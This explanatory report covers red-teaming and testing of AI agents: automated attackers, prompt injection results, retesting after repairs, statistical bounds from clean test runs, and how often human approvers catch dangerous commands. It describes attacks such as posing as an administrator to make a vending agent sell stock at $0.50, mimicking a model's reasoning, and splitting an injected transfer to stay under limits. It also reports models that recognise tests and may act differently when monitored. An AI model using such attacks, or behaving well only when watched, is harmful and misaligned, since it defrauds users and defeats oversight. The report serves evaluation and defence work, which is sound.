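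At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues have since trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by having it attack a varied group of models that were learning to defend themselves at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. The training used about as much computing power as the final training stage of a recent OpenAI production model. They then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had analysed, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human attackers with one attempt and no practice, and GPT-Red substantially outperformed them.

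GPT-Red also worked against a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order new stock worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. People had chosen these three goals and built the simulation.

Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The history of one of GPT-Red's best attacks gives some support for this. The attack imitates the defending model's reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. GPT-Red found this attack independently, but human competitors were already using the same class of attack in spring 2025.

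Developers still pay for human red-teaming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, records that Gray Swan repeated its prompt injection competition through August 2026. Reflection and other developers are now sponsoring a three-week public contest to attack agents as customers actually use them.

### Reading the whole trajectory

After an attack, someone has to establish what the agent did, and its final reply is a poor guide because the attacker may have told it not to mention the attack. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, one judge therefore checked the agent's actions and another checked whether its reply revealed the attack. In the missed-deadline case, the user gets a summary of the day's email with nothing to show that a message is missing.

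Failed attacks are worth reading too. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that an agent may take several steps towards the attacker's goal and then stop. They write down the tool calls that would achieve the goal and measure how far along this path the agent gets:

R = M / K

Here K is the number of tool calls on the harmful path, and M is how many of them the agent makes in order, starting from the first, even if it makes other calls in between. If a fraud requires the agent to read the supplier record, change the bank details, prepare a payment and send it, an agent that stops before sending scores 3/4. A test that measures only the outcome would give this agent the same passing result as one that ignored the injection.

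Zhu and Yang trained an attacking program on these partial scores. In a simulated workplace chat system, its attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best rival program. The target was a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the held-out test had only 16 pairs of task and attack, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

One of their trajectories contains a cumulative violation. A user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contained an injected instruction to send money to an attacker. The agent looked up the scheduled payments and then made two transfers. Each stayed within the single-transaction limit, but together they met the attacker's goal.

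### Fixing the agent and attacking it again

After an attack succeeds, the team has to fix the weakness it exposed. The narrowest fix is to block the wording that worked, but the attacker can then reword it. For the manufacturer, a better fix would be for the harness to hold any payment to recently changed bank details until somebody has telephoned the supplier, which works however the injection is phrased. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for defences in the surrounding system, because some attacks transfer so widely between models that training each model separately seems insufficient.

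The developers should not see all the attacks before they make repairs. If they do, a good result on the retest may only mean that they fixed those particular cases. The red team therefore usually keeps a held-out set of attacks private until the repairs are finished.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week red-teaming exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo tested the classifier that decides whether Anthropic's coding agent may take an action. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories, using three datasets that covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats, and gave Anthropic the successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work, and added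 rules on where different kinds of data could go.

Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared with Anthropic, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out result is more informative because it shows that the repair worked on more than the examples Apollo had shared, though about half of the earlier misses remained. Anthropic does not give a separate miss rate for the held-out set. If that rate also started at 12%, catching half of the misses and losing 2% of the catches would leave it at about 8%. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. It reports no false-alarm rate for the exercise,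 so readers cannot tell whether the stricter classifier also blocked more harmless work. The comparison used the same attacks before and after the repair, so it does not show how the classifier would cope with an attacker who studies the repaired version. The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested did badly against attackers who adapted in this way.

The 2% of lost catches is a good reason to keep successful attacks as regression tests and rerun them whenever the model, instructions, tools or permissions change. Gray Swan did this on a large scale with the 2025 competition. It selected 4,700 attacks and planned to keep the scoring set private so that developers could not tune their models to it. The team should run each attack several times, since Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks did not work reliably when repeated on the same model.

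Stored attacks also go out of date. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted the entire set of human attacks from late 2025, but GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts in the same kind of scenario. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) also points out that an archive of attacks records what worked but not the conditions that made it work. A note that "the agent trusts bank details in an attachment over those on the supplier list" would be more useful to the manufacturer than the text of the fraudulent invoice, because a tester can devise new attacks from it. An agent that resists every stored attack could still fail, and estimating that risk is partly a statistical problem.

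### What the instructions leave out

Red teams mostly find the kinds of failure they are asked to find. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods and compared the instructions for each. Instructions for people usually open with an objective, may suggest topics or strategies, and often state what participants must not do. Instructions for programs usually assign a role, such as expert red-teamer, and often add that ethical constraints do not apply.

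To measure how much the wording matters, the researchers took five sets of instructions from real human exercises and rewrote each for every combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model, with no human participants, then used each version to write attacks on five models, including itself. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

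The differences were modest. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples of harmful behaviour and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. Short and long instructions both led to higher success rates than medium ones. Some of this may be due to other features of the original five texts, because the researchers did not add or remove the examples and definitions themselves. They did vary the kind of harm, which mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model.

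These attacks targeted chatbots, so the percentages are not a guide to how agents will behave. The broader conclusion applies more readily to agents. When red-teamers find few harms of a given kind, that result reflects their instructions as well as the system, and an exercise cannot rule out harms that nobody was asked to look for.

A good security team may never notice an unjustifiable decision, because its instructions usually describe an attacker and a forbidden result, such as stolen data or a payment to the wrong account. In the Gray Swan competitions, the organisers specified the target behaviours in advance and awarded prizes for producing them. Nobody could have won a prize by discovering that an agent pays small suppliers late, which requires no attacker and breaks no access rule. A security specialist could read that agent's whole trajectory and reasonably report no finding.

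The manufacturer could address this by asking testers to find decisions that the agent is permitted to make but that the purchasing manager could not explain to the supplier. Testers would use ordinary invoices, awkward but honest emails and a month when cash is short. A decision would count if the manager, after seeing the trajectory, could not give a reason for it that the supplier would have to take seriously. This is harder to score than a payment to a forbidden account, and two managers may disagree. The studies above measured other kinds of failure, so they do not show how many problems this approach would uncover.

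### Domain experts and members of the public

A different brief also calls for different testers, who don't need to know how to write a prompt injection. An accounts clerk would know that one supplier always sends corrected invoices late, and that treating the corrections as duplicates would leave the supplier unpaid. A supplier would know which refusals could lead a bank to withdraw a small firm's overdraft.

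In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for involving the public. They cite criticisms that in-house red teams may know too much about the system to test it blind, lack diversity, and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name. They add that standard lists of harms are often too general to apply to a particular place or use. The paper describes three exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024.

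The first exercise was part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make three language models give dangerous dietary advice, produce faulty travel plans or reveal the plots of films. In the second, some of the highest scorers attacked office software at a security conference and judged whether an official list of AI risks was useful for red-teaming. The third, run with Singapore's IMDA, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and their languages, which a team working only in English would have struggled to do.

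Kennedy and colleagues describe how the exercises worked but do not count the failures that members of the public found and specialists missed. The exercises also tested what AI systems produced rather than what agents did. The argument for public testers is stronger than the evidence so far. That argument is strongest where the harm depends on circumstances the developer doesn't share, such as what a late payment does to a small business. Outsiders are less likely to help with an obscure weakness in a payment tool, and letting them examine real invoices would expose other people's data. The manufacturer could instead give five suppliers a simulated mailbox and ask them to behave as they normally would.

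### Attacking the rules of a deployment

Sometimes an agent follows its instructions, but the instructions are flawed. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tests for this by changing one rule of the deployment while keeping the agents, their goals and the task the same, so that any difference in behaviour comes from that change.

Chen's experiment was a game in which three agents, each with its own resources, decided how much to contribute to a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined which of them was eliminated. One rule eliminated nobody until the end, when it eliminated everyone. The others eliminated an agent at random, by vote, or because it was the poorest or the richest. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models and 228 combinations of resources and targets.

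Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The all-or-nothing rule was safest for six models, but Gemini 3 Pro did best when the richest agent was at risk. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 combinations.

The rule's wording also mattered. In a separate test with GPT-5.1, the agents eliminated the agent at risk in 81% of cases when the rule identified it and in 22% when it did not, though the payoffs were identical. Leaving out the identity gave only temporary protection, because over repeated rounds the agents worked out the rule from which agents had already been eliminated.

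This is a stylised game with models that are no longer current, and the agents themselves bore the losses, so the percentages are little evidence of what would happen in a purchasing department. The method is easier to transfer. Suppose a manufacturer's instructions tell the agent to put off the smallest suppliers first when cash is short. An agent that obeyed would pass a prompt injection test. To test the rule itself, testers would run the same month again with "pay the oldest invoices first" and compare which suppliers wait and for how long. Chen suggests that the same approach could test rules on escalation, budgets and delegation. Because the safest rule depended on the model, a company that changes its agent's model should test its rules again.

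### Is red-teaming for show?

In 2024 Michael Feffer and four co-authors published a survey of AI red-teaming subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" In later work, Feffer and colleagues say the survey argued that red-teaming generally lacks structure and standards. A company can run an undemanding exercise, keep the instructions private and still truthfully say that experts have red-teamed its product.

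Nasr and colleagues provide the best evidence that this danger is real. Many of the defences they broke had earlier test results that were close to perfect, but misleading because the tests were too easy. Defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Weak tests don't imply an intent to deceive, since a developer who wants a defence to work has little incentive to spend weeks trying to break it.

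Results can also depend heavily on who designs the test. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6. The outside firm Trajectory Labs tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same series, in 72 other scenarios involving browser use. Its attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with no added safeguards and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review on, even though the firm had optimised them against a Claude model. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned that evaluation, which left out protections in OpenAI's own browser software. Both sets of results may be accurate for the scenarios tested, which is a good reason not to rely solely on either a developer's scenarios or a competitor's.

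Defenders of red-teaming can reply that its findings lead to repairs. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training, and GPT-5.6 resists 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Apollo's exercise led Anthropic to change its classifier, which also improved against attacks that Anthropic had not seen. An exercise done only for publicity would not need to test on such held-out attacks. Defenders can also reply that no test can prove a system secure. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can only try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail, so a remaining weakness does not make the exercise a sham.

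These replies are convincing for exercises that include a serious attacker, a repair and a retest, but not when a company reports only that an exercise took place. Feffer and colleagues recommend disclosing the instructions or, where the exact text could help attackers, at least describing details such as the harms covered, the testers' expertise and the time allowed. A head of finance deciding on release should also ask what access the attackers had, which findings led to changes and who chose the retest.

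Disclosure would not satisfy everyone with an interest in the agent. A red team could attack the manufacturer's agent for months, publish its methods and fix every weakness it found, but a small supplier would still think the exercise was for show if nobody had asked how the agent treats small suppliers.

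## How much does a clean test result show?

An agent that passes every test can still fail in use. The number of tests limits how high its failure rate could plausibly be, but after a few hundred clean runs that limit is still fairly high.

### Working out the bound

Suppose an agent fails on a proportion p of its tasks, and each test run is an independent, random example of those tasks. The chance of one clean run is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean result would be. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out solves this equation:

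(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, the test result is compatible with up to about 100 failures a day.

| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 tasks |
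|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

The 100 failures a day is an upper bound, not a forecast. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has had ten actions approved and none rejected. Its true failure rate could be as high as 25.9%, but if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next action fails is 1 in 12, or about 8%. The same calculation for 300 clean runs gives 1 in 302, or about 33 failures a day. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate may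 lead to worse decisions. For example, a head of finance who plans for 100 failures a day might reject an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the clerks.

However, even a low failure rate adds up over many actions. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the expected number of queries and finds that models with similar benchmark scores may differ tenfold in how many failures they would cause at scale.

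An agent can also get a clean result by luck. If a company tested 100 agents that each failed on 1% of runs, about five would complete 300 runs without a failure. Rerunning a test until the agent passes takes advantage of the same luck, so whoever signs the release should ask how many times the team ran the test.

### None out of 720

The July 2026 Trajectory Labs evaluation that found weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol also covered Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic, which commissioned the evaluation, reports that all 720 attempts against each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 failed in auto mode, in which automated checks replace most requests for the user's approval. In real use, a successful attack could have leaked sensitive data or led to financial fraud. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on each model's attack success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%.

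But Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist the same attack again, so ten runs of one scenario provide less evidence than ten different scenarios. If the repeats add no evidence, the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a published report on the model's testing, shows how strongly failures can cluster. An attack program made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Without added safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. If the testers had left out that scenario, they would have recorded 2,600 attempts without a success, and a calculation that treated the attempts as independent would have put the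 upper bound on the success rate at about 0.1%.

Further attempts still have some value. On another set of attacks in the system card, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38%.

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, formally distinguishes a model's accuracy on the items in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. Running each of the 72 scenarios ten times is a good way to measure how reliably the models resist those scenarios, but learning how reliably they resist others mostly requires testing more scenarios.

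In the same scenarios, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded 42 times out of 720 with OpenAI's automatic review and 137 times without it. The 42 successes could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios, which would be fairly weak evidence of a difference when compared with none. The 137 successes without the review must have come from at least 14 scenarios.

Anthropic notes that Trajectory Labs tested the models without either company's own browser protections, and ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high". The results could also change with the new version of OpenAI's automatic review, which was released shortly before Anthropic published them.

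The evaluation does not show how much auto mode contributed, because attacks on the Claude models rarely succeeded even without it. With no added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about two attempts in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. An internal Anthropic test gives better evidence of auto mode's effect. Across 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

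### Failures that nobody notices

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends two questions about any report of zero harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three covers only the number of cases. If a test detects a fraction d of the failures that occur, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(dn)

With a judge that notices half of the failures, 300 apparently clean runs leave room for a failure rate of 2%.

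An agent's failures are difficult to detect. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a request may have several acceptable answers, so a test cannot simply compare the agent's output with one correct answer. Testers can estimate d by planting known failures in old trajectories and counting how many the judge finds. For the manufacturer's payments agent, they might change a bank account number in 50 of the records. That would show whether the judge notices wrong accounts, but not whether it notices that the agent always pays small suppliers last.

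### Attackers and inputs outside the test

A bound from a set of test scenarios applies to cases drawn from the same population, but attackers look for an attack that works and then reuse it. An average success rate of 0.4% across many attacks gives little assurance if one of them works almost every time and an attacker can find it.

The day after Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation. On 27 August, less than three weeks later, he described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Opus 5 in auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios, so it does not contradict the result of 0 out of 720. But it does show that neither a bound of 4% nor one of 0.4% can be relied on against an attacker who studies the product.

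Testers can reduce the problem by holding scenarios back from the developers, as Trajectory Labs did. NIST is doing this on a larger scale. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, its programme, announced in July 2026, tests models on data developers cannot see. Even held-out scenarios cover only the attacks their designers thought of, so the organisation also needs adaptive red-teaming, both before and after release.

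Ordinary inputs can differ from the test too. Suppose the manufacturer's agent handles all 500 of its old test invoices correctly. The upper bound on its error rate is 0.6% if future invoices resemble the old ones. But if only five of the 500 involved a change of bank details, the bound for that kind of invoice is 45%. The overall figure doesn't show this because routine invoices make up nearly all of the test. The manufacturer would need about 300 cases with changed bank details to lower that bound to 1%, and it would probably have to construct most of them.

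Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted measure of whether an agent has been tested enough, and that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover matters such as security, privacy and performance. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment to NIST from Princeton researchers, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. It describes its findings as preliminary but consistent with field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark results and their performance in use. Running the agent on recent real traffic in shadow mode helps close this gap. The manufacturer would want that traffic to include a month-end, a new supplier and some of the badly scanned invoices that a tidy test set leaves out.

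### When the agent changes

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, and even a small change can have a large effect, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8, without safeguards, against prompt injections. In coding tasks, the injections succeeded 7.0% of the time with extended reasoning on and 17.4% with it off. In browser tasks, they succeeded more often with reasoning on (31.5%) than with it off (17.8%). An organisation that switched off reasoning to save money could not tell from the coding results whether its browser agent had become safer.

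Testing the model alone can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes pass a request from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. With these safeguards on, the system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of behaviour. Anthropic still considers the whole system safer because the older model is less capable of causing serious harm.

The manufacturer should retest the whole agent after each change. If it gives the agent a tool for editing supplier records, the 500 invoices the agent handled earlier don't show how it will use that tool. If the model changes, the manufacturer should repeat the full test, because the new model's mistakes may be unrelated to the old one's. It should also fix the model version in its contract where it can, or at least require notice of changes, so that its supplier does not replace the tested agent with an untested one.

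### Models that recognise a test

The bound also depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Opus 5 before its release and contributed its findings to the system card. When asked, the models it tested could reliably tell its evaluations from real use. They seldom suggested unprompted that they were being tested, but AISI cautions that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour without saying so. AISI therefore could not be confident that good results represented behaviour in deployment.

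Other reports describe similar findings. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a newer model that identified tests more often than its predecessor but mentioned them less. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, describes AISI's December 2026 research and reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

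More runs do not solve the problem of models recognising tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 300 runs as tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other 30 runs provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to about 10%. In practice, testers cannot know how many runs to discount, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

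How much this matters depends on the type of failure. An agent that misreads a delivery date will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test. The danger is greater when the model can tell that its developers don't want the behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during evaluation and act differently once deployed. It also warns that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of a test.

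Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by using real documents, consistent tool responses and stakes typical of everyday work. AISI attributes much of the low rate at which models mentioned being tested to its more realistic test environments. Organisations can also compare the agent's trajectories in tests with a sample from actual use. To do that, they need to see what the agent is doing, which is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

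### Learning from limited use

Only real use is a fully realistic test, so an organisation can start with a small amount of it. The manufacturer might first let the agent pay invoices below €500 from established suppliers, with a clerk checking every payment the next day. After 1,000 correct payments, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3% for payments of that kind. Anthropic also introduced auto mode in stages. In August 2026 it became the default for new coding sessions on individual and team plans, but enterprise customers still had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

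A clean record from limited use can still mislead. If a clerk reviews each payment and stops the bad ones, the absence of wrong payments is partly due to the clerk. Taneja and Weber point out that such a record measures the failure rate with review, while the organisation needs to know the rate without it. The manufacturer should therefore count every payment the clerk rejects as a failure by the agent. Attackers can also make the record misleading, because someone with a working injection has good reason to wait until the limit rises from €500 to €5,000.

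### What a pass supports

If an agent handles all 500 test invoices correctly, a head of finance can rule out a high error rate on similar invoices, because an agent that got one in 50 wrong would have had less than one chance in 20,000 of passing. She can also reasonably infer that this version's error rate is probably below 0.6%, if the invoices are representative and the judge would have noticed a wrong payment.

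She cannot conclude that the rate is zero, or that it applies to changed bank details, a new model or a determined attacker. If the test looked only for wrong payments, she also cannot use it to judge whether she could defend the agent's treatment of a supplier it kept waiting. Bousetouane similarly says that a high readiness score means an agent met the measured requirements within the tested scope, not that it will never fail.

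Taneja and Weber propose that an agent should never be allowed to delete data, change access permissions or use stored credentials unattended, however long its clean record, because a good record does not make these actions reversible. The manufacturer could apply the same rule to the first payment to any new bank account and keep sending those payments to the clerk.

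## How often do human reviewers catch an agent's dangerous actions?

Human review makes an agent's actions safer only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. In a large experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people rejected about one dangerous command in seven. Two smaller studies found catch rates of about 40% and 60%, in settings where faults were far more common.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

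Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. In a test environment, they had to approve or reject commands proposed by a coding agent. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

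Human reviewers rejected 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much careful developers miss, because the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who sees a command that would delete her own week's work has more reason to stop and read it. On the other hand, the experiment's commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, whereas dangerous commands in real work often look routine.

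The post does not list the commands, so readers can't tell whether they resemble the examples that Anthropic used to tune its classifier. It also gives no false-alarm rate from the study for the testers or the classifier. This matters because an approver who rejected everything would have caught every dangerous command.

The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

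Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default, but only a very large bias could produce the gap of 75 percentage points between the classifier and the human reviewers. Willison wanted independent confirmation of the post's claims about prompt injection, but he finds this part convincing and writes that "confirmation fatigue is real". The classifier would still have let through 11% of the commands. The 13.6% figure for human reviewers is less certain than the gap, and it is a poor guide to what an experienced engineer would catch on her own servers.

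### How much a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic published enough data to work out what a human reviewer adds to a classifier. Testers rejected 6 commands that the classifier allowed, and the classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved. The other numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
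| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%).

The main reason people add so little is that they caught few commands of any kind. But they did even worse on the ones the classifier missed, which is a problem for anyone who estimates the safety of two layers by multiplying their miss rates. The chance that a dangerous action gets past both layers is

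P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(person misses, given that the classifier missed)

Replacing the last term with the person's overall miss rate assumes that the two layers fail independently. In this experiment, that assumption would give a joint miss rate of 11.0% × 86.4%, or 9.5%, with people catching about 16 of the commands the classifier missed. They caught 6, and the actual joint miss rate was 10.4%. If the layers did fail independently, a discrepancy this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100.

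A likely explanation is that some dangerous commands are hard for both the classifier and people to recognize. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 dangerous commands are obviously dangerous and 100 look like routine work. The classifier catches 95% of the obvious ones and 35% of the others, while people catch 15% and 2%. Overall, the classifier catches 89% and people about 14%, much as in the experiment. The classifier misses 110 commands, and people catch about 8 of those, although the shortcut would predict 15. Neither layer influences the other in this example, but people catch fewer than predicted because most of the commands the classifier misses are the ones that look like routine work.

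Multiplying the two miss rates can give a figure much further from the true rate when the human reviewer is better at the job. Suppose a manufacturer's head of finance believes that a check misses 11% of fraudulent payments and that her clerk misses 20%. Multiplying these gives a combined miss rate of 2.2%. But the frauds that pass the check may have the most convincing paperwork, and if the clerk misses 60% of those, the true rate is 6.6%. To find out, she would have to test the clerk on frauds that the check has already missed.

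Anthropic also measured the two layers separately, so the combined figure of 89.6% doesn't account for how the software might affect the clerk's review. In a working system, a clerk who knows that software has already checked a payment may read it less carefully. Or the software may leave so few payments to approve that the clerk gives each one more attention.

### More than fatigue

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session still approved it about 83% of the time, so people would have missed most of the commands even if everyone had stayed that alert.

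Some users hardly read permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people don't always understand the requests they see, and that they pay less attention to a warning the more often it appears.

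Automation bias can affect even people who are trying to check the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people wrote small Python functions with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one of the less obvious requirements but passed the automated checks. Participants caught 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

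Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they caught one, so asking whether they were sure would have revealed little. The time they spent was a better sign. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. Programming skill also helped. The six beginners caught 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers caught 57%, though these groups were small. Dissanayake and colleagues found no such benefit from experience with AI agents.

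A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

People can do better when a request is easy to understand. In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 American adults who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, approving or rejecting each of its 18 actions. The prompts described the actions in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. They also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

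The catch rate depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 participants, 27 refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 4 stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a user might welcome the phone call even if they hadn't asked for it.

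Yan's 60% is still probably optimistic for an agent in daily use. The session took about 11 minutes, which leaves little time for fatigue, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. A clerk at the manufacturer might go for weeks without seeing a fraudulent payment, and would have less and less reason to expect one.

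### What users approve in real work

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. In March 2026, it reported a figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 99 in 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface appear to be irreversible. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of prompts, so they could in principle be rejecting every dangerous command and some harmless ones, though the experiment makes that hard to believe.

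A long run of approvals is not good evidence that a reviewer trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. A clerk who approves every payment to one supplier for a month may not have decided that the agent should pay that supplier unsupervised.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Part of the difference may be that developers can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, but have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. Even so, the figure suggests that users are willing to object to an agent's proposals when the question is about the work itself and comes up less often.

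Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

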